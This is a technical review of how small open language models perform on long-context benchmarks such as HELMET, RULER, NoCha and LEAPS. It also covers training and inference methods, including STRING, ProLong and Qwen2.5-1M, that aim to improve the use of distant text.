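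| Phi-3 mini | 97.8 → 50.1 | 62.5 → 46.7 | 53.1 → 5.8 | 23.3 → 0.6 | 28.2 → 29.9 | 19.1 → 23.7 | 65.6 → 78.7 |
| Phi-3 medium | 91.6 → 24.5 | 66.1 → 44.8 | 52.6 → 6.6 | 39.8 → 3.3 | 22.7 → 26.9 | 21.4 → 24.8 | 62.6 → 73.2 |
| Mistral NeMo | 99.9 → 14.6 | 67.8 → 40.0 | 66.3 → 0.0 | 32.7 → 0.5 | 31.0 → 22.5 | 25.3 → 18.5 | 68.6 → 84.0 |
| Ministral 8B | 98.9 → 12.8 | 66.7 → 35.2 | 67.4 → 0.0 | 36.7 → 0.4 | 28.8 → 25.0 | 22.7 → 11.5 | 71.3 → 84.4 |

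Scores on long documents often rise with length because the 8K version of the test includes only the opening of each document, so a model can't use it to answer a question about the end of a novel. In the other categories, the test includes the relevant material at every length.

### Finding one passage

On questions that one or two passages could answer, ProLong, Llama 3.1 8B, Jamba-1.5-Mini and MegaBeam scored between 57 and 63 at 128K, 4 to 11 points lower than at 8K. Most of the advertised window was therefore usable for finding a single fact in a large collection of documents.

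Mistral's two models failed at much shorter lengths. NeMo's recall score fell from 95.6 at 16K to 65.6 at 32K, and Ministral 8B's fell from 95.1 at 32K to 30.9 at 64K. At 128K, both did considerably better on the Wikipedia questions than on recall, perhaps because those questions are about the real world and the models had learned some of the answers in training. They could not have learned the randomly generated codes used in the recall test.

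In many retrieval tests, including the needle test, the question shares words with the passage that answers it. The NoLiMa test removes this overlap. For example, the question might be which character has been to Dresden, when the text says only that someone lives beside the Semper Opera House. To find the relevant sentence, the model has to use the fact that the opera house is in Dresden.

When the researchers put the shared words back, the task became much easier. When they placed the question's words in irrelevant sentences, accuracy fell sharply. In the versions that required more reasoning, the length of the text affected accuracy more than the needle's position did. Asking models to reason step by step improved their answers, but they still struggled, especially beyond 16K tokens.

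NoLiMa suggests that high retrieval scores are a less reliable guide to performance when people phrase questions in their own words. A question about "getting out of the agreement early" may share no words with a clause headed "Termination for convenience". Using the document's likely wording in the question may therefore help.

### Comparing and citing passages

Re-ranking requires a model to judge many passages and keep track of the best ones. Llama 3.1 8B's re-ranking score fell each time the input grew longer, from 67.0 at 8K to 51.7, 43.4, 32.8 and 14.0 at 128K. At 128K it could still find almost any item it was asked for by name, with a recall score of 95.2, but it was poor at deciding which items were best.

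GPT-4o also dropped from 86.9 to 50.0, so part of the decline must come from the task itself. Longer texts have more passages to compare, so picking the best ten is harder even for a model that uses its whole window well. ProLong held up best among the small models in the table, with 22.5 at 128K. Mistral NeMo and Ministral 8B scored zero at both 64K and 128K, probably because they no longer produced usable lists.

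Length affected citation scores the most. GPT-4o's score hardly changed between 8K and 128K, while every small model in the table scored 4 or below at 128K. Llama 3.1 8B had already dropped from 36.3 to 10.9 by 32K. The score combines correctness and citation quality, and *HELMET* finds that models good at one are not necessarily good at the other. A model may find the right facts in a long prompt but cite the wrong sources or none at all.

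Citation scores also fell for larger open models as the input grew. Llama 3.1 70B scored 44.3 at 8K, close to GPT-4o's 45.4, but 29.8 at 64K and 7.5 at 128K. Alibaba's smaller Qwen2.5-14B-1M, released in January 2025, dropped much less, from 41.9 to 27.1, so a small model can keep most of its citation score at 128K.

When answers had to cite sources, the usable window of a small model from 2024 was therefore much shorter than its retrieval scores suggested. Llama 3.1 8B had already lost about a quarter of its citation score at 16K tokens.

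### Questions about novels and summaries of them

Jamba-1.5-Mini was the best small model from 2024 at answering questions about novels and film scripts. It scored 54.2 at 128K tokens, about 5 points behind GPT-4o and 11 ahead of Llama 3.1 8B. This is consistent with AI21's own results on novels.

Jamba's summaries were poor at every length, scoring 17.1 at 8K and 18.1 at 128K, while GPT-4o gained 15 points over the same range as it saw more of each document. Jamba could evidently find details in the added text when asked about them, but it did not include more of the important ones in its summaries. Because the summaries were already poor at 8K, the way AI21 trained the model to write long answers seems a more likely cause than its small cache.

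Llama 3.1 8B stopped benefiting from additional text at about 64K tokens. Its score on long-document questions rose from 25.2 at 8K to 44.6 at 64K, then slipped to 43.2 at 128K. GPT-4o improved from 55.5 to 59.3 between 64K and 128K, so the added text contained useful information.

Models scored higher on summaries of lawsuits than on summaries of novels. At 128K, Llama 3.1 8B scored 38.8 on lawsuits and 15.3 on novels, while GPT-4o scored 53.5 and 32.9. Llama 3.2 3B beat Llama 3.1 8B on lawsuits, with 39.7, but scored lower on novels, with 12.1. Legal documents often restate the main facts of a case, so missing a passage may harm the summary less.

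### True and false claims about recent novels

Famous novels are an unreliable test because models may have been trained on them, along with summaries and reviews. Some benchmarks change the characters' names to keep models from answering from memory. *One Thousand and One Pairs* (Karpinska, Thai and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-4 Turbo, given excerpts from such altered novels, identified both the original novels and the changed names.

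The NoCha test uses four classic novels and 63 novels from 2023 and 2024. People who had read the books wrote 1,001 pairs of claims, one true and one false, about the same event or character. In an example on the NoCha website, the true claim is that a character cannot work out what kind of portal a certain key opens, and the false claim is that she has the skill to do so. The model receives the whole book and one claim at a time, and must label the claim true or false. It gets credit only if it labels both claims in a pair correctly, so random guessing scores 25%.

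The books average 127,000 tokens, and each model was tested only on those that fit its window. New readers of six of the books checked 152 claims and agreed with the original labels on 148, so the claims are not especially hard for people.

| Model | Window | Pairs correct, explaining first | Pairs correct, answer only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 128K | 55.8% | – |
| Claude 3 Opus | 200K | 49.4% | – |
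| Command R (35B) | 128K | 19.6% | 22.5% |
| Command R+ (104B) | 128K | 17.3% | 13.7% |
| Phi-3 mini | 128K | 9.3% | 14.5% |
| *Random guessing* | | 25% | 25% |

Every open model that Karpinska and colleagues tested scored below chance. In RULER's plain needle-in-a-haystack test, Command R had found the needle in 98% of prompts at 128K tokens.

A score below chance does not mean that Command R learned nothing from the books. With the shorter prompt, it labelled 331 of 445 true claims and 197 of 445 false claims correctly, or 59% of all claims, where guessing would give 50%. It got both claims right in 100 pairs. The number of pairs in which it got exactly one right is therefore

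331 + 197 − 2 × 100 = 328

The model gave both claims the same label in those 328 pairs (74% of the total), usually calling both true. It may have recognized the characters and events the two claims shared without checking the detail that differed. Phi-3 mini gave both claims the same label in 73% of pairs, but its accuracy on single claims was 51%, barely better than guessing. GPT-4o gave both claims the same label in 42% of pairs.

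In a sample of 121 pairs, 12% could be settled with one or two sentences from the book, 40% needed a longer passage, and 48% needed evidence from across the book. The six commercial models got 59.8%, 47.6% and 41.6% of these three groups right, respectively. Even the pairs that needed only a sentence or two were much harder than a needle test, perhaps because the relevant sentence fits naturally into the story. Karpinska and colleagues left the open models out of this analysis because their scores were too low.

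The researchers tested the effect of length more directly with four short-story collections. They asked about the same claims twice, giving the model only the relevant story in one run and the whole collection of about 129,000 tokens in the other. Claude 3 Opus lost up to 44.5 percentage points with the whole collection, GPT-4o lost less, and the Gemini models changed little. Length therefore caused much of the failure in some models, but all of them also made many mistakes with the story alone.

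A model can also label a claim correctly but explain it wrongly. In a sample of GPT-4o's correct answers, 22% came with a faulty explanation, such as one that used evidence from the wrong scene. Anyone relying on a model's explanation of why a claim about a long document is true should check the passage it refers to.

### Learning from many examples

Classifying short texts is the only HELMET category in which small models reliably did better with longer prompts. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 71.3 at 8K to 83.9 at 128K, and Jamba-1.5-Mini reached 91.0, ahead of GPT-4o. *HELMET* suggests that the heavy chat training of commercial models may make them less likely to learn arbitrary labels from examples.

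Even models that could hardly retrieve anything at 128K kept improving at sorting as the prompts grew longer. Mistral NeMo's recall score at 128K was 14.6, but its sorting score rose at every step, from 68.6 to 84.0. It scored 76.0 at 16K and should have stayed at about that level if it had used only the last 16K tokens of each longer prompt, so it seems to have gained something from the earlier examples. The sorting prompts contain many examples of each class, so a model that misses some can use others, whereas each key in the recall test appears only once.

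A model may be able to do these tasks without understanding all the examples together. To classify "How do I replace a lost card?", it may only need to find a similar question earlier in the prompt and copy its label. ManyICLBench, a benchmark from November 2024, separates such tasks from those that require the whole set of examples. Among 11 open-weight models, the best performed well up to 64K tokens on the retrieval-like tasks, but many had already dropped sharply at 16K on the others. Hundreds of examples were therefore a good use of a small model's window when the new case was likely to resemble one of them, but a much riskier use when the model had to work out a general rule.

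### Counting, following changes and predicting behaviour

Counting requires a model to account for every relevant entry, in any order. In RULER, Llama 3.1 8B's scores fell first on counting. Oolong, a 2025 benchmark, focuses on this kind of reasoning and aggregation over long inputs.

In October 2026, Yen, Mani and colleagues (2026), in *LEAPS*, tested two other abilities that need most of the input, and included Llama 3.1 and ProLong among 30 models. Six tasks measure state tracking, in which each change acts on the result of the one before:

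state after step t = change t applied to the state after step t − 1

In one task, the prompt describes 100 tables, each with five cups and three balls, then a long series of swaps. The model has to say where the balls at one table end up. Only about one swap in a hundred involves that table, so it has to pick out the relevant swaps and apply them in order. In another task, the model reads a set of program files followed by months of edits, and has to reproduce a few lines as they stand after the last edit.

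The other six tasks measure pattern learning. For example, a model might get a long record of someone's chess games and have to predict that player's next move in a position new to that player. The model cannot copy the answer from the prompt, but more games should make the prediction easier.

Yen and colleagues compared the models with simple strategies that make almost no use of the prompt. For the cups, the strategy is to name random positions, and for chess it is to play a random legal move. The averages below are in standard deviations:

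z = (score − mean score on the task) / standard deviation

The means and deviations cover all models and lengths, and a negative number is below average. "Simple strategy" is the level a model has to beat.

| Model | State tracking, 8K | 32K | 128K | Pattern learning, 8K | 32K | 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple strategy | −0.16 | −0.32 | −0.40 | 0.13 | 0.00 | −0.04 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.20 | −0.33 | −0.51 | −0.29 | −0.65 | −1.16 |
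| ProLong 8B | 0.27 | −0.25 | −0.40 | 0.28 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.51 | −0.11 | −0.45 | 0.49 | 0.25 | −0.73 |
| Gemma 4 31B (2026) | 0.31 | −0.24 | −0.46 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (2026) | 2.07 | 1.45 | 1.28 | 1.59 | 1.52 | 1.24 |

At 8K, Llama 3.1 8B scored slightly below the simple strategy on state tracking and further below it on pattern learning, so a shorter prompt would not have made it good at either. ProLong had some advantage over the simple strategy at 8K but lost almost all of it by 32K. At 128K, it scored about the same as a strategy that ignores nearly everything in the prompt.

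Chat training probably accounts for part of Llama 3.1 8B's weakness in pattern learning. Meta's base version, without chat training, scored −0.26 at 128K against −1.16 for the chat version. ProLong, which also started from Llama 3 8B, lost nothing from its own lighter chat training.

Over two years, models improved less on these tasks than on retrieval. Gemma 4 31B scored above 99% on recall at 128K but did no better than the simple strategy on state tracking. It clearly beat the simple strategy on pattern learning, so Yen and colleagues' finding that the strongest open models are close to the simple strategies applies mainly to state tracking. GPT-5.6 Sol was far ahead on both tasks.

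More reasoning did not solve the problem for open models. Several models that write out their reasoning did worse than their base versions, often because they listed every swap and ran out of room before answering. The researchers had told the models not to solve the tracking tasks with code. Outside such a test, it would be sensible to let a model write a short program to apply the swaps, since a program would track them more reliably.

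In a task about piles of coins, most steps add or remove a single coin and about one in ten swaps two piles. Swaps were harder for the tested models on short prompts, where scores fell by as much as half when nine steps in ten were swaps. At 128K tokens, scores on both versions of the task were about 60%, lower than a model would get by repeating the number of coins each pile had at the start.

### The last part of Llama 3.1's window

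*LEAPS* also repeated HELMET's four recall tasks. At 128K, Llama 3.1 8B scored 72.5, compared with 95.2 in HELMET, although it still scored 97.3 at 64K. The gap was larger for Llama 3.1 70B, which scored 37.8, compared with 90.7 in HELMET.

The likely reason is that the two studies measure length differently. Yen and colleagues used Llama 3's tokenizer, so their 128K prompts fill the whole window, while HELMET's stop at around 105,000 of these models' tokens. If the tests are otherwise comparable, most of the decline happens in the last fifth of the window. ProLong, whose window is four times as long, scored 92.0 on the same prompts. People who use Llama 3.1 for retrieval would therefore do well to keep prompts to about 100,000 tokens.

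### Weaknesses that are already there at 8K

Comparing Llama 3.1 8B with GPT-4o at 8K and 128K, the two ends of the range, helps separate the effect of length from a general difference in ability. If GPT-4o's lead is about the same at both lengths, length has not hurt the small model more than the large one. The last two columns show that lead, calculated from the *HELMET* scores.

| Category | Llama 3.1 8B at 8K | 16K | 32K | 64K | 128K | GPT-4o's lead at 8K | GPT-4o's lead at 128K |
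|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.7 | 99.2 | 95.2 | 0.0 | 4.7 |
| Retrieved passages | 70.8 | 68.8 | 66.5 | 65.8 | 59.5 | 3.1 | 10.7 |
| Re-ranking | 67.0 | 51.7 | 43.4 | 32.8 | 14.0 | 19.9 | 36.0 |
| Citations | 36.3 | 26.7 | 10.9 | 13.1 | 2.9 | 9.1 | 41.4 |
| Long-document questions | 25.2 | 32.6 | 40.5 | 44.6 | 43.2 | 16.6 | 16.1 |
| Summaries | 21.3 | 24.2 | 27.5 | 26.7 | 27.0 | 7.0 | 16.2 |
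| Many examples | 71.3 | 76.4 | 77.9 | 81.4 | 83.9 | 11.3 | 2.4 |

Length most clearly hurts citation, where Llama trails GPT-4o by 9 points at 8K and 41 at 128K. Dividing the material into shorter prompts should therefore help a great deal. In re-ranking, more than half of the 128K gap already exists at 8K. Shorter prompts would help there too, but Llama would still be much worse than GPT-4o at ranking passages.

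On long-document questions, GPT-4o leads Llama by about 16 points at both the shortest and longest input lengths. This does not prove that Llama used the longer text as well as GPT-4o did, because the questions that become answerable with more text may be easier or harder than those about the opening. In summaries, the lead more than doubles because GPT-4o keeps improving as it is given more of the document, while Llama levels off at 32K.

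Some failures have little to do with the size of the window. Yen and colleagues also ran GraphWalks, in which the prompt lists the links in a network and the model has to trace connections through them. Llama 3.1 8B already did poorly at 8K tokens, scoring 2.5%, and scored 4.7% at 128K. ProLong's score fell from 29.3% to 12.1% over the same range.

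## From October 2024: why distant text is used poorly, and training that helps

Some weaknesses of the 2024 models were already present at 8K tokens, but others appeared only as the prompt grew. Researchers have proposed three causes for the decline with length. Models may have had too little training on tokens that are far apart. Their long training documents may have been the wrong kind. Or a longer prompt may make answers worse even when the model can find all the relevant information. The remedies would be longer training sequences, better documents and shorter prompts, respectively.

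### How often training covers long distances

A sequence of L tokens contains many pairs of neighbouring tokens but only one pair that spans its whole length:

number of pairs at distance i = L − i

The share of pairs more than a fraction x of the sequence apart is therefore about (1 − x)². A quarter of all pairs are more than half the sequence apart, and 6% are more than three quarters of it apart.

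Short documents reduce these shares further. An, Zhang and colleagues (2024) cut SlimPajama, the text collection that Fu and colleagues and Gradient used, into pieces of at most 2,048 tokens and counted the distances between pairs of tokens (*Why Does the Effective Context Length of LLMs Fall Short?*). Fewer than 20% of pairs were 1,024 or more tokens apart, and fewer than 5% were 1,536 or more apart.

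To see whether this matters, they trained two 1.3-billion-parameter models from scratch on 1 trillion tokens each, one with 2K-token sequences and the other with 4K. During training, they measured the longest text in which each model could still find at least two of four hidden numbers. The 4K model reached 1,400 tokens after 400 billion tokens of training, while the 2K model needed about 1 trillion. But both models could handle 1,280 tokens once their training had included about 100 billion pairs at that distance. The number of examples at a given distance therefore seems to matter more than the nominal training length.

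An and colleagues could not directly vary how often each distance occurred, and 4K tokens is much shorter than the windows of the 2024 models. They could not repeat the count for Llama 3.1 because Meta has not published the lengths of its training documents.

If long distances are the problem, models should have most trouble with the opening of a prompt, because the question usually comes at the end. An and colleagues ran the four-needle test on 13 publicly available models, and all of them failed most often when the needles were in the first third of the text. HELMET also found weak results for items at the very start of long prompts. Llama 3.1 8B became much worse when the needles were more than about 90K tokens from the question. Even if every training sequence filled its 128K window, only about 9% of token pairs would be that far apart.

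### STRING: replacing the longest distances

If a model's longest distances are poorly trained, it might do better without them. STRING, the method that An and colleagues built on this idea, changes the distances while the model is running and needs no further training:

new distance = d, if d is less than S

new distance = d − S + W, if d is S or more

Here d is the real distance, S is a third of the window and W is 128. For Llama 3.1, S is about 43,700 tokens. A token 30,000 positions back gets the rotation for its real distance, while one 120,000 positions back gets the rotation for about 76,400. The largest distance used is about 87,500. One drawback is that tokens at two different real distances can now get the same rotation. The model needs the nearest 128 tokens to write fluently, so W reserves the shortest distances for them.

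These are RULER scores at 128K tokens:

| Model | Retrieval | Variable tracking | Word counting | Question answering | All 13 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.6 | 70.4 | 36.2 | 58.8 | 77.0 |
| with STRING | 94.0 | 88.1 | 37.6 | 62.7 | 80.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 78.9 | 59.2 | 39.8 | 47.6 | 66.6 |
| with STRING | 92.7 | 95.6 | 50.0 | 63.0 | 81.7 |
| Qwen2 72B | 48.0 | 79.0 | 70.3 | 47.2 | 53.7 |
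| with STRING | 91.2 | 98.4 | 83.7 | 52.2 | 84.6 |

Llama 3.1 70B is 10 points behind the 8B model without STRING but slightly ahead with it, so the 70B model's poor result probably came from poor training on long distances between tokens rather than a general weakness.

The base version of Llama 3.1 8B improved from 66.0 to 95.2 on the four-needle test. The chat version improved from 46.4 to 52.5 on InfiniteBench, but three quarters of that gain came from one task, looking up values in a long list of keys, where the score rose from 42 to 83. Scores on multiple-choice questions about novels rose from 65.5 to 70.3, and scores on open questions hardly changed.

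Word counting barely improved in Llama 3.1 8B with STRING. HKUNLP's *Why Does the Effective Context Length of LLMs Fall Short?*, the project's code page, lists a score of 75.1 for naming the three most frequent made-up words and zero for naming ten common words from a list. Long distances are therefore unlikely to be the main reason this model counts badly.

Other methods of avoiding long distances did not work as well as STRING. Dual chunk attention, which Alibaba uses with its Qwen models, lowered Llama 3.1 8B's RULER score to 74.4, and with two similar methods the model scored 74.4 and 76.8. HKUNLP suggests that STRING does better because it usually keeps the tokens of a needle at consecutive distances. The group also proposes using STRING as a diagnostic test, because a model that improves with it probably needs more training at long distances.

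An and colleagues also varied how many distances they replaced. Scores on the needle test rose until they had replaced about a third of the window, then levelled off. In the models they tested, replacing between a third and a half of the distances did not lower scores.

### ProLong: books, code and short text

*How to Train Long-Context Language Models (Effectively)*, the Princeton paper on ProLong, focuses on training data. The researchers trained Llama 3 8B in a series of runs, each on 5 billion tokens in sequences of 64K, and changed one ingredient at a time. They gave each version the same chat training before testing it, because some improvements appeared only after chat training.

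In one comparison, 60% of the training text came from long documents, and only the kind of long document varied. The other 40% stayed the same. The scores are averages at 32K and 64K tokens, and the last column covers six HELMET categories.

| Long documents | Recall | Re-ranking | Many examples | Summaries | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 84.1 | 28.1 | 67.5 | 37.0 | 50.9 |
| Books | 94.9 | 30.7 | 72.2 | 37.7 | 53.8 |
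| Code repositories | 99.2 | 29.0 | 61.2 | 36.2 | 52.3 |
| Half books, half code | 96.0 | 29.4 | 73.9 | 37.9 | 54.6 |

Each code document joined all the files of a software project. Code was best for recall, perhaps because exact names recur in files that are far apart. Books helped more with learning from examples, and the mixture had the best average.

Training only on long documents made the model worse at long-context tasks. Its perplexity on books kept improving as the share of long text rose, but after chat training, its recall and its answers to questions about retrieved passages became much worse. The team suspects that a model specialized in long text is a poor starting point for ordinary chat training. A mix of 60% long and 40% short text gave the best average. The quality of the short text also mattered. The long-context average was 54.6 with a selection of educational web pages,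 Wikipedia, mathematics and similar sources, and 52.9 with SlimPajama.

The final recipe used 20 billion tokens in sequences of up to 64K and another 20 billion in sequences of up to 512K. The 512K stage took 12,200 H100 hours, more than five times as much as the 64K stage. For chat training, the team used only short conversations, averaging 1,200 tokens. Adding artificial questions about long documents lowered the average score from 55.7 to 54.1 when they were 1% of the data, and to 43.3 when they were half. The LWM group, however, had found that its model's needle accuracy collapsed without such questions. The Princeton team suggests that in earlier projects the artificial questions compensated for too little training on long documents.

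Training at 512K also improved results at 64K. The team took a model that had finished the 64K stage and trained it on 4 billion more tokens, in one run at 64K and in the other at 512K. These are the scores on inputs of 64K tokens:

| Training | Recall | Retrieved passages | Re-ranking | Many examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64K stage only | 96.5 | 52.7 | 22.8 | 70.6 |
| 4 billion more tokens at 64K | 95.0 | 56.4 | 28.0 | 78.8 |
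| 4 billion more tokens at 512K | 98.5 | 56.9 | 32.9 | 79.2 |

One possible explanation is that longer training sequences contain more pairs of tokens that are far apart. In a full 64K sequence, only 6% of tokens have another token 60K positions before them, while in a full 512K sequence, 88% do. Just under a quarter of the text in ProLong's 512K stage came in 512K pieces. With that mix, a distance of 60K still occurred about six times as often per training token as in the 64K stage.

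ProLong beat Llama 3.1 8B in five of the six HELMET categories, averaged over 32K, 64K and 128K tokens, but its overall lead was small (60.2 against 59.0). Its largest gain was in re-ranking (33.2 against 26.6), and it lost on summaries of lawsuits (40.5 against 46.1). *How to Train Long-Context Language Models (Effectively)* puts ProLong's long-context training at 5% of Llama 3.1's, based on the 800 billion tokens Meta reported for its 405B model.

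Judging claims about whole novels remained very hard. On NoCha books under 75K tokens, ProLong got 28.4% of the pairs right and Llama 3.1 8B got 17.3%, while guessing would give 25%. On books of 75K to 127K tokens, both scored about 17%.

### Which long documents help

In October 2026, Jia, Zhou and colleagues at Tencent tested the choice of documents more closely in *Which Long Documents Matter?* They extended the context window of the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to 128K tokens several times, using 6 billion training tokens each time. Training on randomly chosen natural documents of at least 128K tokens gave better results than training on sequences packed from the ordinary range of documents. The difference at 128K was about 2.5 points on HELMET and 3.3 on RULER, and there was hardly any at 8K.

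A long document is not always useful for learning long distances, because it may consist of passages that have little to do with one another. To find better ones, the researchers had a model predict each token twice, once from a short stretch of preceding text and once from everything before it. They called a token "key" if the longer context made it clearly more predictable and the resulting probability was high enough. They kept a document if

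key tokens / tokens scored > 0.05

Scoring only the first 64K tokens of each document worked about as well as scoring 128K and took less than half the time.

Across three training runs, using the selected documents instead of random long ones raised the average HELMET score from 51.1 to 55.6 and the RULER score from 78.0 to 81.3. Selecting documents for general quality, as measured by perplexity, compressibility or another language model's judgment, did no better than choosing them at random.

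Retrieval benefited most. At 128K, recall rose from 62.8 to 83.5, while re-ranking improved by about 4 points and question answering on long documents by no more than 1. Word counting and variable tracking showed no consistent gain and were slightly worse at 128K.

All the natural documents in this comparison were long, so the random and selected sets contained long distances about equally often. The selected set did better because more of its distant text helped to predict what came next. The frequency of long distances, which An and colleagues counted, is therefore only part of the explanation.

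Jia and colleagues also tried mixtures in which about two thirds of the text was short. Filling the remaining third with random long documents raised the HELMET average by 1.3 points over short documents alone, and using selected long documents instead added another 4.6. This may help explain why Xiong and colleagues and Fu and colleagues disagreed about the value of long documents, since the benefit depends heavily on which ones developers use. Selection also helped two larger models, Qwen3-8B and OLMo 3-7B. The study left out code repositories, which ProLong's developers had found useful.

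### Reciting the evidence but failing to use it

Better retrieval would not be enough if long prompts also interfered with reasoning. In October 2025, Du, Tian and colleagues tested this in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* by lengthening problems that models can usually solve. They put each problem's evidence at the start of the prompt and its question at the end, with essays in between. One task was to add up three variables from a list of 50. The others came from standard tests of school mathematics (GSM8K), general knowledge (MMLU) and programming (HumanEval).

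In a separate run, the researchers asked the model to recite the evidence and the question, and counted any deviation as a failure. With about 30,000 tokens of input, Llama 3.1 8B recited 970 of 1,000 MMLU problems perfectly, as many as without filler, but its accuracy at solving them fell by 24.2%. Its accuracy on the sums fell further, from 96% to 37% with only about 7,000 tokens, while its recitation score fell by 8 points. Mistral 7B's accuracy on the sums fell from 68% to 24%, and its recitation score fell by 2 points.

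Essays might distract a model, so the researchers replaced them with blank spaces. At 30,000 tokens, Llama still lost 48 points on the sums and about 7 on mathematics. They then masked the filler completely, so that the model could attend only to the evidence and the question. The columns show accuracy with different amounts of masked filler:

| Task | Llama 3.1 8B, none | 7,500 tokens | 30,000 tokens | Mistral 7B, none | 7,500 tokens | 30,000 tokens |
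|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums | 97.0 | 62.0 | 47.0 | 66.0 | 55.0 | 32.0 |
| Mathematics | 86.1 | 82.8 | 66.5 | 64.5 | 59.7 | 49.4 |
| General knowledge | 62.8 | 46.9 | 41.7 | 53.8 | 46.3 | 42.0 |
| Programming | 57.3 | 35.3 | 7.3 | 34.8 | 26.3 | 26.9 |

With the filler masked, the prompt differs from the short one only in the distance between the evidence and the question. These losses therefore again suggest a problem with how models are trained on distances, a connection Du and colleagues also make. The test may exaggerate the effect, since models never see large empty gaps in training. Llama lost 50 points on programming with 30,000 masked tokens but only 19 with the same number of visible spaces.

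In another version, the researchers put the spaces before the evidence, so that the evidence and question were next to each other. Llama still lost up to 20 points and Mistral up to 17, which distance could not explain. In this version the models could attend to the spaces, which may have taken attention away from the useful text.

No experiment removed both the gap and the visible filler. With RoPE, only relative distances matter, so masked filler in front of the whole problem would leave the model's calculations almost unchanged. The harm from "length alone" therefore probably comes from longer distances and more visible text, not from the token count itself.

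Reciting the evidence can help if the model then works from the recited text alone. On mathematics problems with 26,250 tokens of essays added, Mistral solved 35.5% when it answered directly and 66.7% when it first recited the evidence and then answered in a new, short prompt. This only works if the recitation is accurate, and Du and colleagues did not report the method's RULER results for open models because retrieval errors lowered their scores. The main experiments covered only two open-weight models and at most about 30,000 tokens of filler, less than a quarter of Llama's window.

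### Chroma's tests of newer models

Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) describes similar declines in 18 models, most of them commercial. Chroma sells retrieval software, which developers use to put less text into a prompt, so it has a commercial interest in showing that long prompts work badly. Troynikov and Huber, who wrote the study with Hong, are cofounders of the company. The three published their code, so others can check the results.

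The most practical experiment used 306 questions about earlier conversations between a user and an assistant. Models received either the whole history, about 113,000 tokens on average, or only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. Every model, including Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3 models, did better with the short version. Reasoning before answering improved both scores but did not close the gap. The experiment cannot show whether models had trouble finding the relevant parts or using them, because the short version removed the need to search.

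Needle tests showed that accuracy depends on the kind of text as well as the amount. Chroma hid a sentence in essays about the best writing advice from a college classmate, then added similar sentences about advice from a professor or a high school classmate. One distractor lowered accuracy, four lowered it further, and the drop grew as the text got longer. Shuffling the essays' sentences improved accuracy in all 18 models, which Chroma could not explain.

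Moving the needle among 11 positions made no noticeable difference. If long distances were still the main problem, needles near the beginning should have been harder to find. These newer models may have had enough training on long distances, in which case distracting text would be the more likely cause of their errors.

### Retraining Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1

If the main problem is that models are poorly trained on long distances between tokens, training on longer sequences should improve results inside the old 128K window. Later versions of two 2024 model families provide a further test of this.

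Alibaba's Qwen2.5-1M models did improve there. According to the *Qwen2.5-1M Technical Report*, Alibaba took unfinished Qwen2.5 models that it had trained on sequences of up to 32K, and continued at 64K, 128K and 256K. In each of these stages, 75% of the sequences had the maximum length. The table shows the 14B model's RULER scores after each stage:

| Longest training sequence | Score at 4K | Score at 64K | Score at 128K |
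|---|---|---|---|
| 32K | 96.8 | 76.4 | 37.6 |
| 64K | 96.5 | 86.7 | 56.0 |
| 128K | 96.5 | 93.0 | 83.8 |
| 256K | 95.6 | 91.9 | 87.6 |

Raising the training length from 128K to 256K still added almost 4 points at 128K, much as ProLong's 512K stage had helped at 64K. The change to 256K also lowered scores at 4K and 64K by about a point each.

The finished chat models allow a more direct comparison, because Alibaba also ran the ordinary Qwen2.5 models with dual chunk attention and YaRN's adjustment of attention scores, which together replace the unfamiliar distances without changing the weights. LV-Eval, the other test in the table, consists of questions about long documents. All scores are at 128K tokens.

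| Model and test | Trained to 32K, original distances | Trained to 32K, replaced distances | Trained to 256K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, RULER | 31.4 | 55.1 | 84.4 |
| 14B, RULER | 53.0 | 78.1 | 92.2 |
| 7B, LV-Eval | 13.6 | 41.1 | 48.3 |
| 14B, LV-Eval | 18.4 | 43.6 | 47.6 |

Replacing the distances recovers about four fifths of what long training achieves on LV-Eval, so most of the original failure on that benchmark came from unfamiliar distances. On RULER, replacing them recovers about half. Alibaba's long training included artificial tasks such as finding a paragraph by keyword and reordering shuffled paragraphs. These resemble RULER's retrieval tasks, so they may have raised RULER scores more than they would raise scores on realistic questions.

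Nemotron UltraLong is a less favourable case. In *From 128K to 4M*, researchers from NVIDIA and the University of Illinois trained the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B on 1 billion tokens for each of three new context windows. That is about 950 full sequences for the 1M model and 240 for the 4M model. Training took 5 to 13 hours on 256 H100s. They then repeated chat training using only examples shorter than 8K tokens, and kept this stage brief so that the model would not lose its new long-context abilities.

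In the table, the RULER and LV-Eval columns are averages over all tested lengths up to the limit shown. "Short tests" is the average of five tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming.

| Model | RULER to 128K | RULER to 1M | LV-Eval to 128K | InfiniteBench | Short tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 88.3 | 61.3 | 26.6 | 24.7 | 61.5 |
| UltraLong 1M | 86.6 | 79.1 | 28.1 | 32.1 | 62.5 |
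| UltraLong 2M | 85.0 | 78.2 | 30.0 | 32.5 | 61.1 |
| UltraLong 4M | 84.2 | 78.0 | 29.1 | 30.4 | 61.0 |
| ProLong 8B | 88.9 | 71.2 | 25.6 | 23.5 | 40.8 |
| Gradient Llama 3 8B | 82.4 | 77.8 | 14.1 | 28.6 | 37.4 |

All three UltraLong models found a hidden number every time, at every length up to their limits. As expected, they did much better than Llama 3.1 8B on inputs beyond 128K, since the original model wasn't trained at those lengths. Within the original 128K window, LV-Eval scores rose by 1.5 to 3.5 points, while RULER scores fell by 1.7 to 4.1, with larger drops for the models with longer windows. The RULER averages include lengths from 4K up, so they could hide an improvement near 128K.

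The training data may have limited the gains. Few documents are a million tokens long, so the researchers joined shorter ones and let the model attend from one document to another. As in Gradient's joined sequences, the distant text is seldom relevant, and Jia and colleagues' results suggest that its relevance matters. ProLong's developers had found that blocking attention between documents worked better, but allowing it, with a marker between documents, worked better in the NVIDIA team's early experiments.

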